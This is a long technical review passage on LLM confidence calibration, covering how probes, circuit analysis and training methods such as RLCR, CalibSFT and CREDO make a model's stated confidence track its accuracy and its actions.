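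Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new problems, and the confidence probe up to 85%. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

Finding two probes at right angles is weaker evidence that they measure separate things than it seems. Random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions are already nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.02 in absolute value. Probes at right angles can also give identical readings. For example, if two activations always have the same value, probes that each read a different one will always agree, even though the probes' cosine similarity is 0.

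Miao and Ungar's further tests are more convincing. They found several directions that predicted accuracy and several that predicted stated confidence, then looked for the combinations of the two sets that correlated most strongly with each other. The correlation was at most 0.40 on new problems. When they removed the ten best accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe retained at least 96% of its explanatory power.

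They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. The probe estimated the chance of success on each problem, and the researchers steered the model by the amount that would on average make it state that figure. For example, Llama's average stated confidence on maths problems was 45% without steering and 37% at a steering strength of −0.25, so if the probe gave a problem a 37% chance, they would steer at about −0.25. They averaged 50 stated confidences per problem and compared the result with the model's accuracy over 50 separate attempts.

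| | Calibration error before steering | Calibration error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

These are large improvements in self-prediction, and they show that the activations supported a much better forecast before the model had written any of its answer. But the steering adds nothing to the probe's estimate. It makes the model state a number set by an outside system, and a developer could show users that number directly. Miao and Ungar didn't test whether a steered model would act on its new confidence, so the result provides little evidence about commitment.

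Miao and Ungar also report that solving a problem interferes with judging one's confidence in it. When they prompted the model for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. When they prompted it only for a confidence, the similarity reached +0.26. They attribute the difference to the reasoning process, but they requested the confidence first and took the activations from the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so at most the prospect of solving the problem could have caused the difference.

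### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B that produce high confidence numbers. Probes and steering directions don't identify these parts. The researchers collected questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and measured the change in its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. For their main analysis, they kept the cases where this preference fell sharply.

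They traced the fall to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting less than 1% of the connections between components removed 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three sets of questions.

In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared four kinds of substitution. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". They substituted the right answer, a synonym ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") and an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across the questions they tested, all four lowered the preference for high numbers by about the same amount. They conclude that these components make the model confident in what it said, regardless of whether it is true.

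The choice of cases could explain much of this. The researchers kept only questions where the correct answer lowered confidence, and so selected questions on which the model didn't recognise the truth. If a model firmly takes Feilden for an architect, the commitment reading requires it to have low confidence in every alternative, including the correct answer, "politician". The ten most important components were entirely different in the cases where the correct answer raised Qwen's confidence, so the model could sometimes recognise the truth by other means.

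Steering the ten main components reduced calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. This supports the claim that these components cause high stated confidence. Steering is less useful as a practical correction, because a standard formula applied to Llama's stated numbers reduced the error to 0.008 without changing the network. Lowering every stated confidence could also reduce the error this much.

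### Detecting and correcting errors

A model that evaluates its answer separately from producing it could detect mistakes that its token probabilities don't reveal. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal at the line break reveals such mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, judged in a new prompt whether each answer was correct, and then answered again.

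Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Token probability didn't predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but stated confidence did (0.74). A probe at the line break predicted this considerably better still, as expected for a judgement that Gemma itself makes.

Predicting which corrections will succeed is harder, because success depends on the facts. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence barely predicted these successes (AUROC 0.52). The probe reached 0.61 for Gemma, and 0.77 in a similar test on Qwen 2.5 7B. Stated confidence therefore left out some information in the activations about whether the model could fix its mistake, though not much in Gemma's case.

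Patching showed that the line break can cause error detection. Kumaran and colleagues measured detection with d′, which is 0 when a model's judgements don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. But ablating the line break alone had almost no effect. Ablating it together with the answer's last token impaired detection more in some layers than ablating the last token alone, so the two probably hold overlapping information.

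In the same experiment, a probe at the token just after the line break could also predict Gemma's judgements, but restoring the activations there did not bring back error detection. The probe showed that the information was present at that token, but the model didn't appear to use it from there.

### Encoded accuracy and the two readings

A separate evaluation of the answer is compatible with both readings, since it could be a judgement of whether 1848 fits the treaty question or a forecast of whether the model's answer will turn out right. One result suggests that it is a judgement of the answer. In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma check wrong answers that it had not produced. It detected these better than its own errors, and best when they were implausible. The evaluation evidently doesn't depend on having written the answer, which makes it similar to P(True).

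If a model's activations predict its accuracy better than its stated confidence does, the stated confidence is not yet a good self-prediction, but it matters whether the difference is in calibration or in discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether models' forecasts of news events would prove correct. For a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, the probe roughly halved the calibration error of stated confidence, from 0.093 to 0.044, but both had an AUROC of 0.76. The stated confidence ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did and only needed rescaling. For a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78, so it must have used information that was missing from the stated confidence.

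In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in Qwen3-4B, which stated confidence in 97.5% of its answers to maths problems. They trained a probe to detect confident errors and used it to trigger a change in later layers. This changed 82% of the unwarranted "yes" replies to "no", along with 11% of the warranted ones. The AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

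The gap between the probes' predictions and the models' stated confidence shows that better forecasts were possible, but not that the models had already made them and failed to report them. Each probe was trained on thousands of answers that researchers had already marked, and a model doesn't have that record when it states a confidence. The probe may have learned which kinds of question are hard, which Ashuach and colleagues found can often be predicted just as well from another model's activations.

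Models may not have a single internal estimate of accuracy to report. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correctness on science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. Across five models, no two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were much closer to perpendicular. By contrast, the confidence directions that Miao and Ungar found on maths problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and exam questions, though only slightly in Qwen. Models may therefore have a fairly general mechanism for stating high or low confidence but more specialised information about when they are right.

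The auditor's test with a tally and a stranger's suggestion could also show which reading fits the stored signal, if the tally comes at the start of the prompt. If the tally lowers the signal at the line break only when 1848 is the model's own answer, the signal includes a forecast based on the model's record. If the tally doesn't change the signal for either the model's answer or the stranger's suggestion, the model is probably assessing only the date, or not using the tally until someone asks for a confidence.

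## Training a model to predict its own errors

If a probe predicts a model's accuracy better than the model's stated confidence does, a developer could try training the model to state a better estimate. In supervised training, researchers choose the confidence the model should state and train it to reproduce that number. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own number, and researchers reward it based on whether its answer was right.

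### Training on examples

Supervised training needs a target confidence for every example, but there is no answer key for confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) used the model's accuracy on each type of question as the target. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, answered about 10,000 arithmetic problems, mostly additions and subtractions of varying difficulty. If it got 19% of one type right, the researchers trained it to state 19% after every answer of that type, right or wrong.

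The target confidence for each answer is the model's average accuracy on that type of question, so the model is trained in self-prediction. The target doesn't depend on whether the model can solve the particular problem. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. If confidence is read as commitment to an answer, low confidence in this one would clearly be a mistake.

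They then tested GPT-3 on two unfamiliar groups of problems. Problems in the first had several right answers (for example, "Name any prime number below 208"), and the second was mostly multiplication and division. The table gives Brier scores.

| | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
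| Best constant from the training problems | 0.341 | 0.153 |

GPT-3 was right far more often on the first group than on the training problems, so its confidence needed to rise, and it did, though not enough. The constant scored badly mainly because it was 0.311 too low, which added 0.311² = 0.097 to its Brier score. The best possible constant, equal to the new accuracy, would have scored about 0.244, so GPT-3's 0.220 was better than any constant. On multiplication and division, the best constant would have scored 0.146, and GPT-3 did slightly worse.

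GPT-3 may have learned only which problems look hard. Lin and colleagues tested this with a simple statistical model that used only the operation, number of digits and number format. GPT-3 beat it by 0.05 on multiplication and division, but by only 0.007 on problems with several right answers. Surface features therefore explain much of GPT-3's result on the second group, but not all of its results.

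*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a preregistered study, set a confidence target for each question instead of each question type. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The targets ranged from 5% for questions it never got right to 95% for those it always got right. Cacioli then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by the target. The preregistered plan limited training to questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

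The planned experiment failed. On new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. It failed because Gemma's answers were close to the all-or-nothing pattern, with 48% of the questions answered right all ten times and 36% answered wrong all ten times. The filter removed nearly every question with a low target, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

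Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 893 whose most common answer was wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on token probabilities. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. But Cacioli chose this change after seeing the first result and describes the outcome as exploratory.

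The rescued model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, each on about half of the questions. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. Such extreme values would be appropriate if Gemma could reliably predict which questions it always gets right, but it could predict this only imperfectly. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would improve the Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.17 without changing the AUROC.

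Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points in this version, so the targets described a more accurate model than the one training produced. The fall was almost the same with and without the filter, which suggests that the wrong answers in the training data weren't the main cause.

### A reward for correctness and confidence

When reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, the model usually writes several solutions to a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is normally 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A lucky guess stated with 99% confidence therefore gets the same reward as a right answer stated with 60%, and nothing in the reward corrects the confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks also score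 "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence every time would have the same AUROC and calibration error.

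Their alternative, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p, and the model then expects p². If the treaty answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 earns 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45 on average, and stating 0.7 earns 0.49. An alternative date with a 0.2 chance would earn at most 0.04. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. (The reward also has an interpretation in terms of bets, which matters for commitment.)

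Without the reward for correctness, the Brier penalty would favor deliberately wrong answers stated at zero confidence. Such an answer would score 0, while an answer with probability p = 0.5 of being correct would score at best −0.25 on average, with confidence reported honestly. With the full reward, the honest report scores 0.25 on average and the deliberate mistake still scores 0.

A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, brings this problem back. The reward would be z + ln q for a right answer and z + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At p = 0.5, the best report earns:

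0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer plus a logarithmic score for its stated confidence. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence then earns ln 1 = 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average if p, the chance that the attempt is right, is below about 0.65. Making a right answer worth 5 points would lower that threshold to about 0.02, but no fixed amount would remove it, because the logarithmic penalty can grow without limit. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

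The derivation does not specify what p is. Once a model has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, p is the share of right answers among the cases the model responds to in the same way. A model that judges the evidence and one that reports its past accuracy on the topic can have the same calibration curve, and they would then earn the same average reward. RLCR trains accurate confidence without determining which of these methods the model uses.

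For the main experiment, the researchers removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence score. The researchers also tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
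|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR's calibration on the familiar questions was nearly perfect, but its discrimination was modest. Its Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by stating 62% every time. The separate classifier, trained on the model's marked answers, did almost as well on these questions. In a second experiment, on maths, the classifier separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

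Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without writing any analysis.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether a model's confidences in its different answers to a question added up to at most 1, as they should if only one answer can be right. The totals were close to 1 on the familiar questions but often higher on others. The reward never compares two answers directly, so this consistency is a by-product of accurate confidence and can disappear when confidence becomes less accurate.

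### How the target determines what the model learns

Suppose the model answers the treaty question eight times. Five answers give 1848, which is correct, and three give 1851. RLCR trains something like P(True), because it scores each stated confidence against whether the accompanying answer is correct. If the model can tell which answer is correct, the ideal confidence is close to 1 for 1848 and close to 0 for 1851.

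In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead score all eight stated confidences against the share of right answers, 5/8 = 0.625. This is close to P(IK), which Kadavath and colleagues trained from repeated answers, except that here the model states its confidence after answering. If the model recognised that 1851 was wrong and stated 0, it would lose reward. As a self-prediction, 0.625 is a correct forecast for repeated attempts at the question, but if stated confidence is read as a commitment, this target penalises the model for reporting its confidence in the answer it gave.

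Neither target was consistently better in tests of Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues got a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.72 when they penalised the absolute distance from the group's success rate. RLCR's answer-level Brier penalty gave 0.17 and 0.72. With logarithmic penalties, which they clipped to keep them bounded, the answer-level version did better, at 0.11 and 0.74 compared with 0.15 and 0.69 for the group version. These averages probably don't show the main difference between the targets, because most of the right-wrong pairs used to compute AUROC come from different questions. Giving the same confidence to right and wrong answers to one question therefore lowers a model's AUROC only slightly.

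In theory, a model penalized by the absolute distance between its stated confidence and z does best by stating 0 or 1. For example, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right loses 0.42 on average by stating 0.7 but only 0.3 by stating 1. Yet training with this penalty gave a calibration error of only 0.16, about the same as training with the Brier penalty. The theory describes the best possible output under a reward, and a model may still be far from it when training stops.

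Other methods use a mixed target. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) introduces DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately and sets the confidence target between the group's success rate and the individual result. With equal weights, the target in the treaty example is 0.81 for each right answer and 0.31 for each wrong one. The average target is still 0.625, but a model that could recognise every right answer would state 0.81 for answers that are always right. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that a mixed target doesn't guarantee calibration. The resulting number is partly a judgement of the answer and partly a forecast for the question, so it is hard to interpret as either.

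*Position* (2026) proposes asking the model for its confidence before it answers and scoring that confidence against the results of repeated attempts. This is a cleaner way to train self-prediction because the model has no particular answer to judge, so the stated confidence can only be a forecast.

### Too few numbers

Even after calibration training, models tend to state only a few different confidence numbers. Fan and colleagues measured this by squaring the share of answers that got each number, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Two numbers used equally often give a result of 2, but if one of them accounts for 90% of answers, the result is only 1.2. For Qwen3-8B, the result was below 10 after ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR or DCPO. On programming problems, the model trained with DCPO gave its highest number to half of all answers, so a user could not use the number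 to pick out the safest quarter.

Part of the explanation is that random variation lowers the expected reward. If the right number is 0.7 and a model states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time, its expected Brier penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 higher than if it always stated 0.7. Training therefore favours stating the same number each time for the same answer. Fan and colleagues note that this doesn't explain why different answers should share a number.

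Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer a further explanation. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually produces. Before training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, including on questions they got wrong. They prove that the push towards a particular number is proportional to how often the model already states it:

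push = share of outputs × (reward for this number − average reward)

Suppose a model should state a confidence of 0.3 but states 0.9 in 99% of its outputs and 0.3 in the other 1%. The expected Brier rewards are −0.57 for 0.9 and −0.21 for 0.3. The push towards 0.3 is the probability of stating it times its advantage over the average reward, or about 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, or 25 times as strong. With eight outputs per question, there is also only an 8% chance that at least one of them states 0.3.

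When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one maths benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model may still have learned something about individual answers from the reward, since its average AUROC across their eight maths benchmarks was 0.82 after RLCR, compared with 0.72 before any training.

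Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers per question and set mixed targets. Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns to state its confidence from both right and wrong answers, but it learns the reasoning and answer only from the right ones. This addresses the problem that led Cacioli to filter out wrong answers, and it keeps the low-confidence examples.

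The table shows the effect on RLCR. The other eight benchmarks cover trivia, reading and general reasoning.

| | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

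CalibSFT also improved the calibration and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods. On its own, it worsened discrimination on the unfamiliar tasks, so this supervised stage is mainly useful as preparation for reinforcement learning.

Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and calculates confidence from the model's probabilities for them:

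confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly instead of waiting for the model to produce a better number by chance. When trained on programming problems and tested on maths, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.117 with CREDO, 0.170 with RLCR and 0.205 with DCPO. CREDO also gave a user 372 possible cut-offs for accepting maths answers, compared with 15 for RLCR.

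Because the model never writes the number down, it can't refer to the number in later reasoning, and a user can't hold the model to it. This matters if the number is read as a commitment, but not if it is read as a self-prediction. A developer could insert the number into the text, but would then need to test whether the model acts on it.

A third remedy addresses the loss of accuracy that calibration training can cause. In *RL-ARC* (2026), Lee and Lee found that, compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR lowered maths accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible output, not what a limited amount of training achieves.

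Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, they penalise the squared gap between the two confidence scores. If the answer is wrong, they penalise high confidence in the reasoning. The Llama model's accuracy recovered to 56.7%, and its calibration error on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

However, with the extra penalties, a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 0.4 for the answer and 0.2 for the reasoning. If a model is usually overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, generally lowering its stated confidence would reduce calibration error even if the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B did seem to get better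 at this, since its AUROC in maths rose from 0.76 to 0.83, but Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC on unfamiliar tasks stayed at 0.54.

The ranking of these methods can also differ between papers. Fan and colleagues and Wang, Luo and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of maths problems. Fan and colleagues found a lower calibration error in maths for RLCR (0.159) than for DCPO (0.217), while Wang, Luo and colleagues found a lower error for DCPO (0.122) than for RLCR (0.145). Their test sets and training details differed, so a small lead for one method in one paper is weak evidence that it is better.

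### New tasks and later training

Some evidence suggests that calibration can carry over between very different subjects. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on maths and tested it on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. The model got very few right, but its confidence was much better calibrated than before training and comparable with that of much larger models. Low accuracy makes good calibration easier, since a model that always states 5% will do well if it is nearly always wrong. The researchers therefore also used measures that depend less on accuracy, and the model did well on those too.

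Other results are weaker. A model that Damani and colleagues trained with RLCR on maths had an average AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects, with a calibration error of 0.25.

After training on trivia, Cacioli's rescued model improved its AUROC on MMLU exam questions from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy on those questions also rose from 54% to 77%, but the accuracy gain needs checking because the trained model wrote its answers in a different format and Cacioli used a different program to read them.

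Transfer is easier to explain if training mostly teaches a model to express information it already has. Lin and colleagues found that 50 examples in the prompt calibrated GPT-3 almost as well as full training did, and so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch which problems it gets wrong. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model's activations. After calibration training, that model expressed low rather than high confidence in most of its errors. Its confidence in correct answers also fell, so part of the change was a general drop in confidence.

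The information a model uses to predict its own errors may differ between tasks. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy through a probe. On test questions from the datasets used for training, these predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. The signals that the trained confidence followed depended on how similar the test questions were to the training data. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes trained in one domain, such as factual recall, did not consistently improve calibration in another, such as maths.

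*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out another gap in RLCR and similar methods, which train confidence in a single answer but not in whether an agent will eventually complete a task with many steps. A model trained this way might still make the overoptimistic forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues found in software projects.

Calibration can also go out of date. If the treaty model learns to state 0.7 and further training then raises its accuracy to 85%, it will be underconfident if it still states 0.7. RLCR partly avoids this while it is running, because it rewards the model's stated confidence based on its current answers. After RLCR ends, nothing corrects the stated confidence if the model's accuracy changes.

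*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured stated confidence on questions about common misconceptions before and after training models for other tasks. The Brier score generally got worse, and it rose by 9.1 points even with a method designed to limit such damage. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that many kinds of confidence scores, including stated confidence, can become much better or worse at ranking a model's outputs after one more pass through the training data.

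A separate forecaster can also go out of date. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained one on answers from successive stages of a model's development, so that the training data would reflect changes in the model's error rate. The forecaster still improved calibration and discrimination on models trained with DCPO and on an early RLCR model. The benefit was less consistent on later RLCR models, whose activations had probably changed more.

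Later training could also help show what a model has learned. An experimenter could train the treaty model for calibration and then teach it the dates of 100 obscure treaties, without training its confidence further. If its confidence rises only for those 100 treaties, it is probably responding to what it now recalls about each one. If its confidence stays at 0.7 for all treaties, it has probably learned its old success rate for the topic.

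## Training a model to state a confidence it acts on

A developer who wants stated confidence to be a commitment needs accurate numbers and a model that acts consistently with them. If a model says with 0.9 confidence that a treaty was signed in 1848, it should give about the same number when the user rewords the question or mentions the consequences of a mistake. It should lower the number if the user pastes in a history book with a different date. It should also be willing to answer the question in a quiz that deducts 4 points for a mistake, and it should write "almost certainly 1848" instead of "perhaps 1848".

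### Scoring a number and betting on it

Suppose a program draws a threshold t at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It submits the model's answer if the stated confidence q is above t and withholds it otherwise. A submitted answer earns z − t, where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a withheld answer earns nothing. This is like paying t for a ticket that is worth 1 if the answer is right. Averaged over all thresholds, the payoff is:

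∫₀^q (z − t) dt = zq − q²/2

The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues is z − (q − z)², which equals 2zq − q² because z² = z. This is twice the average payoff from the bets, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* had already derived the same reward by averaging over thresholds.

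If the treaty answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.9 therefore earns 0.02 less on average than stating 0.7. The loss comes from thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where the program pays up to 90 cents for a ticket worth 70 cents.

Other proper scores correspond to other mixes of thresholds. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues consider smooth rewards that make honest confidence optimal and never favour a less reliable answer. They prove that every such reward is equivalent to averaging a quiz over some mix of thresholds, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

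A model trained to predict its own success and a model trained to bet on its stance therefore have the same incentive, as long as the stated number alone decides what happens to the answer. The two readings differ when the model makes that decision itself. RLCR rewards the stated number, and the bets are only part of the math behind that reward. A model could state 0.7 and then submit its answer whatever the penalty, without losing any of this reward.

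They also differ in how the number responds to reasons. The evidence model and the record model from the earlier example had identical calibration curves and would both earn an average of 0.325 per question from these bets, but only the evidence model would change its number after reading the history book.

### Letting the model decide

A more direct approach is to put the threshold t in the prompt and let the model choose whether to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tried this with a small Qwen3 model. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earned 0. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even when wrong answers had no penalty.

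The researchers had more success when they trained the model to state a number and applied the threshold themselves. On 100 very hard maths problems, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training for correctness alone.

He and colleagues trace the first failure to a step in the usual training algorithm that divides the gap between each output's reward and the average by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose two of the eight outputs for a question are wrong and the other six decline to answer. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, but after the division its training signal is −1.73 in both cases, so the worse mistake isn't penalized more. Without the division, the signals are −0.75 and −6.75.

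Without the division, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, which can make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore scale down the rewards at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly as training goes on. The scaling doesn't change which choice is best.

With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base learned to respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short of the threshold by 38 percentage points on average, so the model still overestimated how much it knew about such facts.

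He and colleagues also compared this method, in which the model itself decides whether to submit an answer, with RLCR plus an external rule that submitted answers when the stated confidence reached the threshold. They scored both by the average payoff from the bets described above. RLCR with the rule scored higher for the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 compared with 0.153) but lower for a 30-billion-parameter model (0.146 compared with 0.188).

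A model trained in this way acts without stating a confidence. A developer could train it to do both by having it first state its confidence as a number. In half of the training cases the number would determine the action, and in the other half the model would choose. The best policy in both halves depends on the same chance of being right, so the stated confidence and the choices should agree if training succeeds.

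### Training the report and the action to agree

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, train agreement directly. In one of their cases, a model reads about a student who has passed none of their courses and must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least:

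100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

The researchers first ask the model for this probability without mentioning any decision or stakes, and average five replies. They then give it the same evidence with a decision to make, and ask for a probability and an action. This lets them measure two failures separately. The model may change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability it has just stated. Since replies to the same prompt vary, the researchers compare any shift in probability with what random sampling would produce.

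The training data combined each of 200 cases, written from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance, with five pairs of costs and eight descriptions of the choice, including insurance, a bet and a trade. The training target was the probability the model had given earlier and the action that probability implied, and it did not include the true outcome.

Training made six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families substantially more coherent, and much of the improvement carried over to subjects and descriptions absent from the training data. A commitment needs this kind of stability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that weaker models required a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet, and the improvement also addresses this weakness.

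The researchers also replaced one or both costs in some cases with irrelevant text. A coherent model should then state its probability but decline to choose. Models trained to notice a missing cost became worse at deciding cases that gave both costs, so the researchers used one model to check for missing information and another to decide. This combination gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models.

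Agreement between a model's stated belief and its actions can also improve when the reward doesn't depend on the stated belief. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) trained agents to gather evidence before answering. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time. Before each move, it writes which answers are still possible, such as "cups 2, 4". This is a set rather than a probability, but it still commits the agent to lifting another cup before answering when it lists two.

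The simulator tracks what each observation rules out, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer given the evidence so far. The reward compares the agent's action with the best action under these probabilities, so a lucky guess gets no credit. With two cups left, lifting one of them gets a reward of about 0, while naming cup 4 gets about −7, even if the cylinder is there.

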